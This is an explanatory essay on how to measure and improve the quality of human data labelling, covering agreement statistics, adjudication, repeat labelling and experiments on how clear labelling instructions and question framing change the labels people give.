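Agreement needs no answer key. Two people label the same items separately, and if they usually choose the same label, the instructions probably mean the same thing to both of them. But they will sometimes agree by luck, especially if one label is much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the two people agree. *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

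Suppose two labellers check 100 chatbot answers for dangerous advice. Each flags five answers, but only two of these are the same. They agree on 94 answers, but the agreement expected by chance is 0.05 × 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.905, so kappa is only 0.37. Kappa is more useful than raw agreement here because the client is paying to find the rare dangerous answers, and the labellers mostly disagree about which those are. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) also reports high raw agreement and low corrected agreement where one answer dominated. James's *Counting on Consensus* discusses how such imbalance and missing labels affect the various measures.

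Krippendorff's alpha can handle more than two labellers and doesn't require everyone to label everything, as He, Leng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* To calculate alpha, researchers divide the disagreement in the data by the disagreement expected by chance and subtract the result from 1. On a rating scale, alpha can also treat 4 versus 5 as a smaller disagreement than 1 versus 5.

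Raters' scores can be close even when there is considerable confusion among the raters. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, two people's ratings of similarity in meaning were within one point of each other on a five-point scale in 81.5% of comparisons, but alpha was only 0.33. For similarity in form, the share was only slightly higher, at 84.1%, but alpha was 0.61.

There is no accepted threshold for good agreement between labellers. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 22 published measures of it, many of them mathematically equivalent. Their interviewees often aimed for high agreement because reviewers expect it, even when they doubted it was the best sign of quality. One had labelled trial transcripts for gender stereotypes. Constant interruptions made it hard to decide whether an exchange contained one instance or three, so her team labelled longer stretches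 of text to improve agreement. A lawyer's repeated insinuation then counted only once, although the interviewee thought repetition mattered to listeners.

People can also agree for different reasons. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), labellers explained their choices, and in about 13% of the dataset some labellers had understood the text differently but still given the same label.

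### Two vendors, one set of answers

Suppose a client sends the same 100 chatbot answers to two vendors. Vendor A tells its labellers to flag any answer that contains a factual error or lacks a necessary warning. Vendor B tells its labellers to flag factual errors only. Vendor A flags 50 answers, and vendor B flags 20 of those 50.

| | B flags | B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags | 20 | 30 | 50 |
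| A does not flag | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The vendors agree on 70 answers. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5, so kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4.

Two labellers at vendor A each flag 50 of the 100 answers, and their labels match on 96. Chance agreement is again 0.5, so kappa is 0.92. If vendor B's labellers are as consistent, both vendors can truthfully report excellent agreement to the client, even though they gave opposite labels to 30 answers.

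The client will discover this only if it pays both vendors to label some of the same items. If it divides the items between them instead, the only clue is that A flags answers far more often than B. *Cross-replication Reliability* (2021) proposes a measure called cross-kappa, which measures agreement between raters from two separate groups or platforms. Low agreement between the groups and high agreement within each suggest that the groups are following different rules.

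A majority vote wouldn't solve the problem. If the client uses two labellers from A and one from B, A's rule wins on all 96 answers where A's labellers agree. The client's policy then depends on how many people each vendor supplied.

### Overlap between outlines

Labellers who draw boxes or outlines rarely produce identical ones, so the usual score for images measures how much two shapes overlap. This score, intersection over union, is the area inside both shapes divided by the area inside at least one. If two labellers draw boxes 40 pixels wide and 100 tall round the same pedestrian, and one box sits four pixels further to the right, the boxes share 3,600 pixels and together cover 4,400, so the score is 0.82. Another common score, the Dice coefficient, is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two shapes' areas. It is 0.90 for the same boxes, so a contract that sets a minimum score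 of 0.9 has to specify which measure applies.

The same error lowers the score far more on a small object. If the pedestrian is far away and each box is only eight pixels wide, intersection over union drops to 0.33. A single minimum score for all objects therefore allows larger errors, in pixels, on nearby pedestrians than on distant ones.

Overlap scores detect loose and misplaced outlines. They don't show whether a labeller chose the right class for the object, and they don't fall when nobody outlines a pedestrian. Two labellers' boxes can also overlap almost perfectly when both are wrong. For example, if a parked van hides a pedestrian's legs, both labellers may end their boxes at the edge of the van when the client wanted the legs included.

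### Expert adjudication

In adjudication, a third person, often an expert, reviews the items on which labellers disagree and chooses the final label. *Quality aspects of annotated data* (Beck, 2023) reports that survey researchers who classify people's occupations often regard two independent labellers followed by an expert as best practice. Adjudication also shows which rules cause disagreements. However, the adjudicator doesn't see items on which both labellers made the same mistake.

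In *CUA-SWE* (2026), a study of AI agents that develop software by operating a computer through its screen, two reviewers labelled records of 32 attempts. An adjudicator reviewed 110 entries on which they differed and changed 17 of the first reviewer's labels. The first reviewer may have been right about the other 93, or the adjudicator may have overruled the original label only for a strong reason. Many of the disputes about the stages of an agent's work were over whether to write "not observed" or "unknown", and a clearer rule might have prevented them.

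Beck describes a study of occupation labels in which agreement was about the same among experts, among laypeople and between the two groups. He warns that people rely too heavily on expert labels once they regard them as the gold standard.

An adjudicator also works for someone. In the example of the two vendors, an expert at vendor A would settle the four disagreements among A's own labellers but not the 30 disputes with vendor B.

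### When the reference answer changes

Repeat labelling means asking a person to label the same item again, preferably after they have forgotten their first answer. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) argue in *Consistency is Key* that researchers should report the results alongside agreement between people, because they show how stable each labeller's judgements are. By their later count, which Harvey and colleagues cite, only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of computational linguistics reported such results. One of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees seemed not to have heard of repeat labelling: "I don't know that that's ever been done."

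In August 2025, Bible and colleagues had the person who wrote their reference answers relabel 232 pictures of Mount Fuji from May. The annotator changed 54% of the exact labels. Only 161 of the pictures received a visibility class both times. If the other 71 all count as changes, the annotator moved about a third of the 161 to a different class. Most of these moves were small. Of the 161 pictures, 94% moved by at most one class, and 89% stayed on the same side of a broader division into good and poor views.

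The other labellers' score of 49.1% therefore looks less like failure. They matched the reference about as often as the reference annotator repeated their own earlier choices, although the two figures treat unusable pictures differently. A client who dismissed labellers for missing these gold items would have dismissed them partly because an expert had changed their mind. Bible and colleagues conclude that the exact class isn't a clean target and that the broader division is safer.

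Reference answers are much more consistent in other work. *Correction as Annotation* (2026) had one labeller, its author, who marked the grammar of medieval Latin documents in which the same phrases recur. The author made the same decision weeks or months later in at least 99% of cases. The paper notes that consistency is easiest with repeated phrases, and that a second person might still have disagreed.

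Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had an expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and give each a function, such as "exchange" or "disruption". The expert did this three times, with five weeks to ten months between readings. Agreement between readings (kappa) was 0.47 to 0.73 for segment boundaries but only 0.17 to 0.29 for functions. The expert had invented the categories, so unfamiliarity with them can't explain the low agreement. But there was only one reader, and the categories were deliberately left undefined, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary labelling with written guidelines.

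Repeat labelling, in which the same person labels an item again later, exposes inconsistent judgements but misses mistakes the person repeats, such as misreading a rule the same way both times.

### Agreement that falls from batch to batch

Quality can also change during a project. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in their native Setswana. After a training round, the students worked through seven batches. Agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, with the steepest drop, from 0.82 to 0.64, between the fourth and fifth. Agreement for the whole corpus was 0.76, which is "excellent" on the usual scale for the measure, so a client who received only that figure would not have known that the later batches were worse.

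Agreement in the Setswana corpus was measured with Randolph's kappa, which assumes that chance would produce every label equally often. For the two people who checked for dangerous advice, Randolph's kappa would be 0.88, whereas Cohen's is 0.37. The decline within the Setswana corpus is still informative, but its figures aren't comparable with Cohen's kappa elsewhere.

Agreement was almost the same on longer tweets and tweets whose language was less certain as on the rest, and working speed didn't explain the decline in agreement either. In later batches, two of the three students more often gave the same label many times in a row, as people do when they stop thinking about each item. Timing was the best predictor of agreement, which was 0.98 on tweets that all three students labelled within a minute of each other and 0.65 on tweets where more than a day separated the first label from the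 last. Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that the students spread out their work because of coursework and tests.

The software hid the students' labels from each other, but three students who reached the same tweet in the same minute may have been sitting together and talking. If they were, the early agreement was somewhat inflated, and the later figures are closer to what three people working independently would produce.

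### The model as a test of its labels

A client can also train a model on the labels and see how well it does on new items. This method detects labels that are too inconsistent for a model to learn from. Some of the researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed thought that labels were valid if they produced an accurate model.

A model's measured accuracy also depends on who labelled the test items. Bible and colleagues replaced 6,147 older training labels, all by one person, with the same number from their students, and the model's accuracy rose from 62.7% to 66.2%. But the test items had student labels too, so the older model lost points wherever its single labeller had set the boundaries between categories differently. The training pictures also differed. The newer model was still 3.0 points better at the broader division into good and poor views, where the students and the reference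 annotator mostly agreed, so some of the improvement is probably real.

A model trained on vendor A's labels would do well on A's test items and badly on vendor B's. Models can even learn the habits of particular labellers. Harvey and colleagues cite work on widely used language datasets in which a model could predict who had written an example.

### Error or information?

Until recently most projects treated disagreement between labellers as error, and some of it clearly is. Labellers get tired, skim and forget rules. And when two of them disagree about whether there is a pedestrian in front of a driverless car, at least one of them is wrong.

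*The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022) argues that researchers lose information when they reduce varied labels to one, because several answers can be plausible. The Setswana tweets support this view. The students disagreed 1,448 times over whether a tweet was negative or neutral, more than three times as often as over any other pair of labels. Abdulmumin and colleagues attribute many of these disagreements to ironic or indirect political comments and would keep the disagreements in the data. They still regard long runs of identical labels as a fault in the work.

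A labeller's confidence is a poor guide to whether their disagreement with others reflects a real opinion or a guess. In the project with the 12 failed quality controls, people could choose more than one label for an item, but 83% of responses contained only one. The labellers mostly had clear opinions that differed from other people's. Repeat labelling is more helpful, because someone who gives the same unusual answer months apart probably means it, while someone who changes their answer may be guessing.

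Harvey and colleagues distinguish five sources of bad or disputed labels:

- Error: the labeller didn't follow the instructions.
- Ambiguity: the instructions don't settle the case.
- Impossibility: the item doesn't contain enough information.
- Subjectivity: the answer depends on personal values or beliefs.
- Identity: the wrong kind of labeller gave the answer, such as an AI system in a study of human preferences.

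The remedy for low agreement between labellers depends on its cause. Training helps with error but not with a blurred photograph, and an option to answer "cannot tell" would help to distinguish blurred photographs from vague rules. Harvey and colleagues cite a study in which managers treated all low agreement as error and rejected many people's work.

The two vendors' disagreement doesn't fit any category on the list. Their labellers followed the instructions, the instructions gave a clear answer in every case, and the chatbot answers contained all the information anyone needed. More training would only make each group better at applying its own rule. It would also be a mistake to keep both labels as a record of human variety, because the labellers might all agree if they had the same instructions. The client has to decide which rule it wants both vendors to use.

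### What researchers publish

Outsiders can rarely tell these cases apart because papers leave out the necessary details. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used an AI model to extract information about 2,667 labelling tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology, published from 2018 to 2025. The papers nearly always reported the basic facts but gave much less information about how the labellers had prepared.

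| Detail | Share of tasks with the detail |
|---|---|
| How the researchers recruited labellers | 90.4% |
| Labellers' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items | 86.0% |
| Guidelines available to readers | 34.1% |
| Labellers' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Labellers' training | 18.7% |

Quality checks also often went unreported. From 2022 to 2025, about 58% of tasks had no reported measure of agreement between labellers, although this includes tasks with a single labeller, where there is nothing to compare. About three-quarters had no recorded method for resolving disagreements. The researchers may have done these checks without reporting them, but readers can't assess them.

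Reporting has improved. Guidelines were available for 20% of tasks in 2018–2021 and 40% in 2022–2025, and mentions of training rose from 13% to 21%. Papers that use people to judge AI outputs still report less than papers that build datasets, even though their main claims often depend on those judgements.

The true rates may be lower, because Kunilovskaya and colleagues searched for papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned human labelling. The AI model also made mistakes, though it matched the final human answers 79.9% of the time, about as often as two human readers matched each other (79.2%). Since two-thirds of tasks had no usable guidelines, readers generally can't check whether two datasets with the same label names applied the same rule.

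## How much do unclear instructions harm labels?

Researchers can measure the harm by giving comparable groups of labellers the same items with different instructions and scoring their labels against the same answers. In one such experiment, precise rules raised accuracy by about 11 percentage points. In another, telling labellers how to treat a handful of unclear cases raised it by about 17 points. But longer or tidier instructions brought no clear gain in two other experiments. Instructions seem to help when they settle the cases that labellers get wrong.

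These experiments measured labelling itself. They used pictures, and mostly crowdworkers, and in each one a single client wanted the same thing throughout.

### How clear are ordinary tasks?

*Clarity is a Worthwhile Quality* (Gadiraju, Yang and Bozzon, 2017) collected ratings of 7,100 tasks that clients had posted on Amazon Mechanical Turk between October 2013 and September 2014. Five crowdworkers rated each task on a five-point scale for goal clarity (how clear it was what the client wanted) and role clarity (how clear the steps were). Both averaged 3.76, or moderately clear.

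Role clarity in this sense is much narrower than in research on stress at work, where it also includes knowing how others will judge the work and who decides when there is doubt. A worker could give a task full marks for the clarity of its goal and steps and still not know what would get her work rejected. Clients often leave this out. In *Confusing the Crowd*, Wu and Quinn (2017) had an expert check 135 Mechanical Turk tasks against popular advice for clients. About 81% of the clients explained what their questions meant, but 77% didn't explain how they would decide whether to accept the answers.

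Gadiraju and colleagues also surveyed 100 workers on another platform, CrowdFlower. About half said that more than 30% of the tasks they worked on were unclear, and 14% put the share above 60%. Even so, 27% completed more than half of the unclear tasks they came across. The researchers argue that clients then mistake workers' confusion for bad faith and refuse to pay them. The survey and the ratings measure how workers see their tasks, but not how many labels were wrong as a result.

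The tasks that Wu and Quinn collected got better marks. Three workers rated each one for its vocabulary, its description of the data the client wanted, and the order of its instructions. The average was 4.10 out of 5, and 125 of the 135 tasks scored at least 3. This surprised the researchers, who had expected the poor instructions that they and their colleagues complained about. They suspect that clients who write confusing tasks get bad data and leave the platform, so only the better writers remain. The workers also judged screenshots without doing the tasks, so they may have missed ambiguities that only appear during the work, such as whether "Draw a box round each pedestrian" includes a child on a scooter.

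Missing information may be a more common fault than muddled wording. *DialCrowd 2.0* (2022), which describes a toolkit for building crowdwork tasks, reports an earlier check of 56 such tasks. Twelve had incomplete instructions, two had instructions unrelated to the task, and only one had vague instructions. Workers may fill such gaps with what they remember from similar tasks, so one client's labels could depend on what an earlier client wanted.

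Some workers say that unclear instructions can also reduce their effort. *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023) reports a survey in which 31.6% of Mechanical Turk workers said that difficulty understanding a task influenced how hard they tried. One complained that clients gave only "super basic, obvious examples". When a question about sentiment or opinion was confusing, 69.1% wanted to know its purpose, making this the most commonly wanted information. A vendor may be unable to tell workers the purpose if its client stays anonymous.

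### Rules against a vague standard

The most direct test of clear instructions uses a distinction from legal theory between rules and standards. A ban on driving faster than 55 miles per hour is a rule because the lawmaker has already decided what counts as too fast, while a ban on driving at "excessive speed" is a standard because whoever applies it has to decide. Rules take more work to write but less to apply, so they should save work overall when people make the same kind of decision very often.

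Labelling and content moderation are both obvious candidates. Facebook has used both forms in moderation. Its public Community Standards leave much to interpretation, while its unpublished Implementation Standards have given moderators explicit directions for handling graphic images.

Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, recruited 307 people through the research platform Prolific and showed each of them 100 photographs of building entrances. Participants had to label every entrance as barrier-free or not barrier-free for a wheelchair user. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three sets of instructions, which stayed on the screen throughout:

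- Rules: the entrance must have no steps, though a doorstep or kerb of up to 2 cm is acceptable. Ramps must be easy and safe to use and must have a handrail.
- Incomplete rules: the entrance must have no steps, though a "small" doorstep or kerb is acceptable if technically necessary. Ramps must be easy and safe to use.
- Standard: a wheelchair user must be able to get in without another person's help.

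Half of each group could also earn a £3 bonus. The researchers would pick ten of a participant's answers at random and pay the bonus if at least eight were correct.

| Group | Accuracy | Seconds per picture | Correct labels per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 85.6% | 2.95 | 17.4 |
| Incomplete rules | 76.8% | Similar to rules | About 16 |
| Standard | 74.9% | 2.56 | 17.6 |
| All participants with a bonus | 80.1% | 3.14 | 15.3 |
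| All participants without a bonus | 78.2% | 2.47 | 19.0 |
| Rules and a bonus | 86.7% | 3.4 | 15.3 |

The last column follows from the two before it and is approximate.

Laux and colleagues report a 14% advantage for rules over the standard. This is a relative gain, from 74.9% to 85.6%, or 10.7 percentage points. Errors fell from about 25 in every 100 pictures to 14, a reduction of more than two-fifths, which is probably the most useful figure for a client.

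Some other numbers in the working paper don't match. The accuracy of the best group, which had rules and a bonus, is 87.5% in the abstract and 86.7% in the results. The effect of rules in a regression is 13 percentage points in the text but 24 in the table's caption. The table's baseline value of 4.27 suggests that the model predicts the natural logarithm of accuracy, in which case neither figure is right. The estimate of 0.13 would then be a relative gain of about 14%, which agrees with the simple averages.

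Rules slowed labellers by about 15% per picture. A client that pays by the hour would therefore get about as many correct labels per minute with the standard as with the rules, but nearly twice as many wrong ones, with no easy way of finding them. Laux and colleagues point out that a client could avoid the cost of the extra time by paying per picture. Labellers would then earn less per hour for more careful work.

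The bonus was worse value. It added only 1.9 points of accuracy on average while making people 27% slower, and the client also had to pay for it. It is unclear how large the bonus was relative to base pay. According to the description of the procedure, participants received £4.50 for the study, which took under five minutes on average, so the researchers call the bonus two-thirds of the base pay. But the instructions for the bonus groups give a rate of £4.50 an hour, which would make the base pay about 35p and the bonus more than eight times as much.

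Participants given the incomplete rules took about as long as those given the full rules, presumably because they had a similar list to check, but were only 1.9 points more accurate than those given the one-sentence standard. They were also slightly less likely than those given the standard to say their instructions had helped a lot (40% against 43%; the figure for the full rules was 56%).

The vaguer standard reduced accuracy mostly on pictures of entrances with barriers. Participants with the standard correctly labelled only 60% of these pictures, compared with 76% for those with rules. Accuracy on barrier-free entrances was much higher, from 86% for people with the standard and no bonus to 95% for those with rules and a bonus. An AI system trained on labels made with the standard could learn to direct wheelchair users to entrances they can't use, and someone who saw only the overall accuracy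 of 74.9% would have little warning of this.

### Who decided the right answers?

An obvious weakness of the experiment is that participants with the full rules knew how their work would be marked, because one of the researchers wrote the answer key by applying those rules. A participant given only the standard might reasonably have judged a gentle ramp without a handrail to be accessible. That answer would be an error under the key, even though her instructions didn't mention handrails.

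Laux and colleagues reply that people given the rules still made mistakes, that the rules came from German building codes, and that differing interpretations of accessibility are undesirable. The last point is debatable, but the objection matters less if the question is whether labellers deliver what the client wants. A real client also judges work by its own definition, even if it hasn't told the labellers what that is. The Indian team that failed to separate dry grass from gravel was in much the same position as the participants given the standard.

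The result is therefore a good estimate of how far labellers miss an unstated preference, but weaker evidence that rules make labels truer. If the building code were wrong about handrails, the group with rules would have repeated its mistake more closely than anyone else.

It is also uncertain how well the 10.7-point figure applies elsewhere. The researchers chose pictures in which the steps, ramps and handrails were easy to see, and each person worked for only a few minutes. A labeller who spends months on such pictures may work out the client's definition from rejected batches. On the other hand, previous labelling experience, which only 26% of the participants had, made little difference. The effect of rules in the regression was about six times as large.

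### Longer text and example pictures

Adding more information to instructions doesn't always reduce errors. *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis* (2022), by Tim Rädsch and colleagues, compared brief written instructions with a longer version that added fuller descriptions, counterexamples and advice on uncommon cases. Severe errors rose by a median of 0.4% in the 4,680 images labelled with the longer text, and there was no significant difference in a statistical model that allowed for other influences. The changes ranged from a fall of 31.7% to a rise of 14.8%, so the longer text may have had very different effects in different parts of the work.

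In a third version, Rädsch and colleagues added example pictures to the longer text, which did improve the labels substantially. Laux and colleagues cite the study as evidence that more informative instructions raise accuracy, but it supports that claim only for instructions with pictures. A later comparison of labelling companies, *Quality Assured* (2024), used the same three levels of instruction.

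The two experiments are compatible if extra words help only when they change labellers' decisions. The full rules about entrances included a height limit and a handrail requirement, which could determine the labels for many of the 100 photographs. Part of the longer biomedical text covered uncommon cases. Advice about a case that appears in one image out of a hundred can't raise average accuracy by more than one percentage point, even if every labeller reads and follows it. Such advice may still be worth writing if the uncommon case is dangerous.

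The same project included a survey of people who label biomedical images for a living. Laux and colleagues report that the labellers named unclear instructions as the greatest cause of problems in their daily work. This conflicts less with the ratings of crowdwork tasks than it may seem to, because someone who labels images all day repeatedly meets uncommon cases, and a few of these can cause most of the trouble while barely affecting the average.

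The arrangement of questions in a labelling task can change the labels, even when the wording is not the problem. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Christoph Kern and colleagues randomly assigned labellers to five versions of a task about hate speech and offensive language in tweets. The versions arranged the questions differently, for example on one screen or on separate ones. The share of tweets labelled as hateful or offensive varied between versions, and so did the predictions of models trained on the labels. There is no agreed answer key for hate speech, so the differences don't show which version was best. But a client that copies another client's guideline word for word may get different labels if it lays out the screen differently.

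### Finding the unclear cases first

A client that doesn't know which cases will confuse labellers can ask them. Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease (2021), in *In Search of Ambiguity*, tested a method called Find-Resolve-Label on Amazon Mechanical Turk:

1. Find: workers read the draft instructions and search the internet for pictures that the instructions don't settle. They give each one a short name, such as "toy dog".
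2. Resolve: the client picks some of these pictures and marks each as a yes or a no. The software adds them to the instructions.
3. Label: other workers do the actual labelling with the new instructions. If a trial batch is still poor, the client can repeat the first two steps.

The task was to say whether a picture contained a dog. A client building a driverless car might want wolves to count, because the car should avoid them too, and an online shop might want stuffed toys to count. The researchers wrote three versions of the question, gave each two possible meanings, and compared five kinds of instructions. Nine workers labelled each picture.

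| Question, and what the client counted as a yes | No examples | Random examples | Unclear cases, pictures | Unclear cases, names | Unclear cases, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog: real dogs only | 75.6% | 83.0% | 88.0% | 91.0% | 91.4% |
| Dog: also wolves and foxes | 70.1% | 66.4% | 89.5% | 91.0% | 87.0% |
| Fake dog: similar animals | 47.8% | 59.0% | 68.5% | 79.0% | 81.8% |
| Fake dog: toys, statues, cartoons and so on | 78.7% | 85.5% | 85.8% | 87.0% | 86.4% |
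| Toy dog: small breeds | 69.1% | 78.7% | 89.2% | 91.0% | 88.3% |
| Toy dog: children's toys | 92.9% | 96.0% | 93.5% | 96.9% | 96.6% |

Averaged over the six tasks, accuracy was 72.4% with no examples, 78.1% with random ones and 89.3% with the names of unclear cases. The gain was much larger when the client's meaning was unusual. Most people already take "toy dog" to mean a toy, so examples could add only four points. Naming the unclear cases added 31 points when the client wanted wolves to count as "fake dogs", which hardly anyone would guess.

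Random examples sometimes lowered accuracy. When wolves and foxes counted as dogs, accuracy on these animals was 37.0% with no examples and 14.8% with random ones. Naming the unclear cases raised accuracy to 74.1%. About a quarter of the answers were still wrong, probably because some labellers couldn't tell wolves from huskies.

In the two tasks with the least intuitive definitions, most of the nine workers chose the wrong answer on unclear pictures when they had only random examples. The workers shared the ordinary understanding of the words, so high agreement did not indicate quality here either.

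Pradhan and colleagues found ambiguities in their own question that they had missed before the search. One worker submitted a chihuahua with the name "toy dog", which is how they learned that the phrase also means a small breed. Another sent a photograph of a man, which they took for spam until they recognised the television personality known as Dog the Bounty Hunter. A busy client might well have rejected that answer and refused to pay.

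The search also requires the client to pay a first group of workers, give them a starting example, and sort through what they send. In the pilots, some workers submitted ambiguous images that had nothing to do with dogs, so the search instructions were also unclear. Of 15 workers searching independently, nine found a correct example, and only four of the 15 examples were useful. When each worker could see what earlier ones had found, 14 examples were correct and five were useful. A client needs only a few useful examples if those cases cause most of the errors.

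The test probably overstates how much the method helps. The 40 pictures that workers labelled included unclear cases that other workers had found through the same kind of search. An ordinary set of photographs would contain far fewer chihuahuas, robot dogs and other unclear cases, so better instructions would change fewer labels.

### Do workers read long instructions?

One objection to this advice is that nobody reads long instructions, and Wu and Quinn's second experiment gives it some support. They wrote eight versions of a task in which workers extracted information from a picture and entered a shortened web address. The control version broke seven common guidelines for clients. Each of the other versions followed one guideline, such as using bullet points or giving examples, and broke the other six. Fifteen workers did each version.

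No version differed significantly from the control in accuracy. With so few workers, a difference had to exceed 32 percentage points to be significant, so the experiment could not have detected even an effect as large as the one Laux and colleagues found. The version that named the tools to use differed from the control by 30 points, just under the threshold. Many workers had forgotten to shorten the address, and this version and the one with examples both dealt directly with that mistake. Workers given either version were significantly more accurate than those given the weakest of the other versions. The version with bullet points, which added no information, differed from the control by about three points.

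The version that explained how the client would accept or reject work was 199 words long, while the others averaged about 91. The share of viewers who accepted the task was 45 percentage points lower for this version than for the control. Wu and Quinn attribute the drop to length, which is plausible, though a list of reasons for rejection may also have put people off. Either way, workers were less willing to accept the one version that told them how the client would judge their work, and knowing this is an important part of role clarity in the wider sense.

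A long guideline is a drawback on a crowdwork platform, where people can scroll past a task. Length matters less at a labelling firm, where salaried staff can't decline a project because of it. They can still skim the guideline, especially if they have a daily target to meet.

People also seem to use instructions when they are short and within sight. Participants who had the entrance rules beside every photograph spent longer on each photograph than those who had the standard, and got more of them right. In the dog experiment, naming the unclear cases worked better than showing pictures of them in all six tasks, although a name takes only a few words. So the objection is a good reason to keep instructions short, but not to leave out the cases that matter.

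### Cases that no rule covers

No set of instructions can cover every case. The dog experiment suggests that labellers can often work out the answer from a similar case. Workers who learned that a robot dog didn't count, but saw nothing about stuffed toys, labelled stuffed toys correctly 100% of the time, up from 22%. They had apparently understood that the client wanted real animals. But on miscellaneous cases that the examples didn't cover, accuracy fell from 88.9% with no examples to 80.0% when workers saw the names of other unclear cases, and some workers may have applied the examples too broadly.

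Legal theorists would expect standards to work better where cases are rare and differ from one another. Laux and colleagues add that experts may benefit from standards, since a doctor labelling scans knows things that no guideline contains. This is a reasonable guess, but their experiment didn't test it. The client may also get the doctor's own judgement where it wanted its policy applied. A compromise is to write rules for the common cases, state the purpose so that labellers can reason about the rest, and give them a way to report cases they can't decide.

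Specialists at the Linguistic Data Consortium, which produces language datasets, revise their guidelines in rounds. In each round, trusted labellers work through a sample, discuss the cases they disagree on, and agree on how to resolve them. The guidelines are then updated to match. This process is slow and depends on labellers who stay long enough to discuss their decisions. Cheaper versions for crowdworkers have had mixed results. In one experiment that Pradhan and colleagues describe, workers reconsidered their answers after reading an argument for the opposite one. Accuracy rose, but spending the same money on additional labels raised it more. Additional labels help correct random mistakes, but are less useful for questions that most workers misunderstand in the same way.

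Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen argue in *Better pay, clearer guidance* (2025) that testing the design of instructions is a necessary step towards common standards for labelling. A test is fairly cheap when a few hundred crowdworkers can finish it in minutes, and much cheaper before a project than during it. A client that discovers halfway through that cyclists shouldn't count as pedestrians must either pay people to redo the existing labels or train its system on labels that follow two different rules.

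## What happens when labellers are given conflicting or changing aims?

In the experiments on clear instructions, one client wanted the same thing throughout, but in many labelling projects aims conflict or change. A labeller may disagree with the policy she has to apply. Her client may have two aims that clash on some items, or may change its rules halfway through, so that old and new instructions circulate together.

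The evidence on these problems is uneven. Experiments show that people label differently depending on whether a client asks for an opinion, a fact or a verdict. The best sources on clients with two aims are two AI developers' own accounts of projects from 2022. Most public information about changing rules comes from leaked documents and press reports, which contain no measurements of the labels before and after a change.

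### Opinion or policy?

Suppose a labeller finds a post hateful, but the social network's policy allows it. Whether she should mark it as hateful depends on what the client wants to learn. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two ways of labelling. In descriptive labelling, the client wants each labeller's own view, as in a survey. In prescriptive labelling, the client wants everyone to apply the single view set out in its guidelines.

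A researcher studying what different groups regard as hate speech needs descriptive labels, while a social network training a model to enforce its policy needs prescriptive ones. Röttger and colleagues object to datasets whose creators never chose between the two. The labels then mix policy with opinion, and users of the data can't tell which is which.

In one experiment, 60 people were randomly divided into three groups of 20, and everyone marked the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

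| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two labellers. The figures imply that one label was roughly four times as common as the other, which is why 74% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.20.

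Because people were assigned to groups at random, those given detailed guidelines probably held opinions as varied as those of the people who gave their own. Most of them seem to have set those opinions aside. The experiment didn't measure whether anyone minded, and applying a researcher's definition for a few minutes is a mild test. Setting opinions aside may be harder for a moderator who has to spend all day approving posts she finds repugnant.

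The result for the group given the short definition is the most useful warning for clients. Its members knew that criteria existed, but they agreed with each other no more than people who gave their personal opinions did, and the posts that divided one group didn't differ systematically from those that divided the other. When a client mentions a policy without explaining it, labellers apparently give their own opinions, which then look like applications of the policy.

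In prescriptive labelling, low agreement points to mistakes or gaps in the guidelines, but in descriptive labelling it may reflect the differences of opinion that the client wanted to record. The experiment showed that detailed guidelines made labels consistent, but it didn't score the labels against an answer key, so it doesn't show how closely they matched what the guidelines' writers meant.

### A fact or a verdict?

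Labels can also depend on whether a question sounds like an accusation. People answer "Is this dog large?" and "Does this dog break the ban on large dogs?" differently, even though the two answers should be the same.

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, invented a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet code for apartment buildings and a policy for comments in an online forum. Each rule depended on three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each policy they took 2,000 pictures or snippets of text and collected answers from Mechanical Turk workers in two ways:

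- Factual questions: 20 workers said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the rule. If a worker saw at least one of the features, the researchers counted the item as a violation.
- Normative questions: 20 workers read the rule and said whether the item broke it. They also marked the features that justified their answer.

The factual questions produced more violations under all four policies. The difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and pets. For 11 of the 12 features, workers who could see the rule were also less likely to report the feature.

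For individual items, the two kinds of question gave significantly different results for 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. The figure for comments could be due to chance, since the test could flag up to 5% of items that way. Among meals on which at least a fifth of the factual labels disagreed with the rest, 63.3% had significantly different results. The wording of the question therefore affects labels most in borderline cases, which are also the ones people are likely to appeal.

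Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the accused the benefit of the doubt. A wrong verdict could make someone lose a pet, which is more serious than misdescribing a dog in answer to a factual question. Part of the gap between the factual answers and the verdicts may arise because three factual questions give a worker three chances to say yes. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since workers who had the rule gave similar verdicts whether they considered the features before or after deciding.

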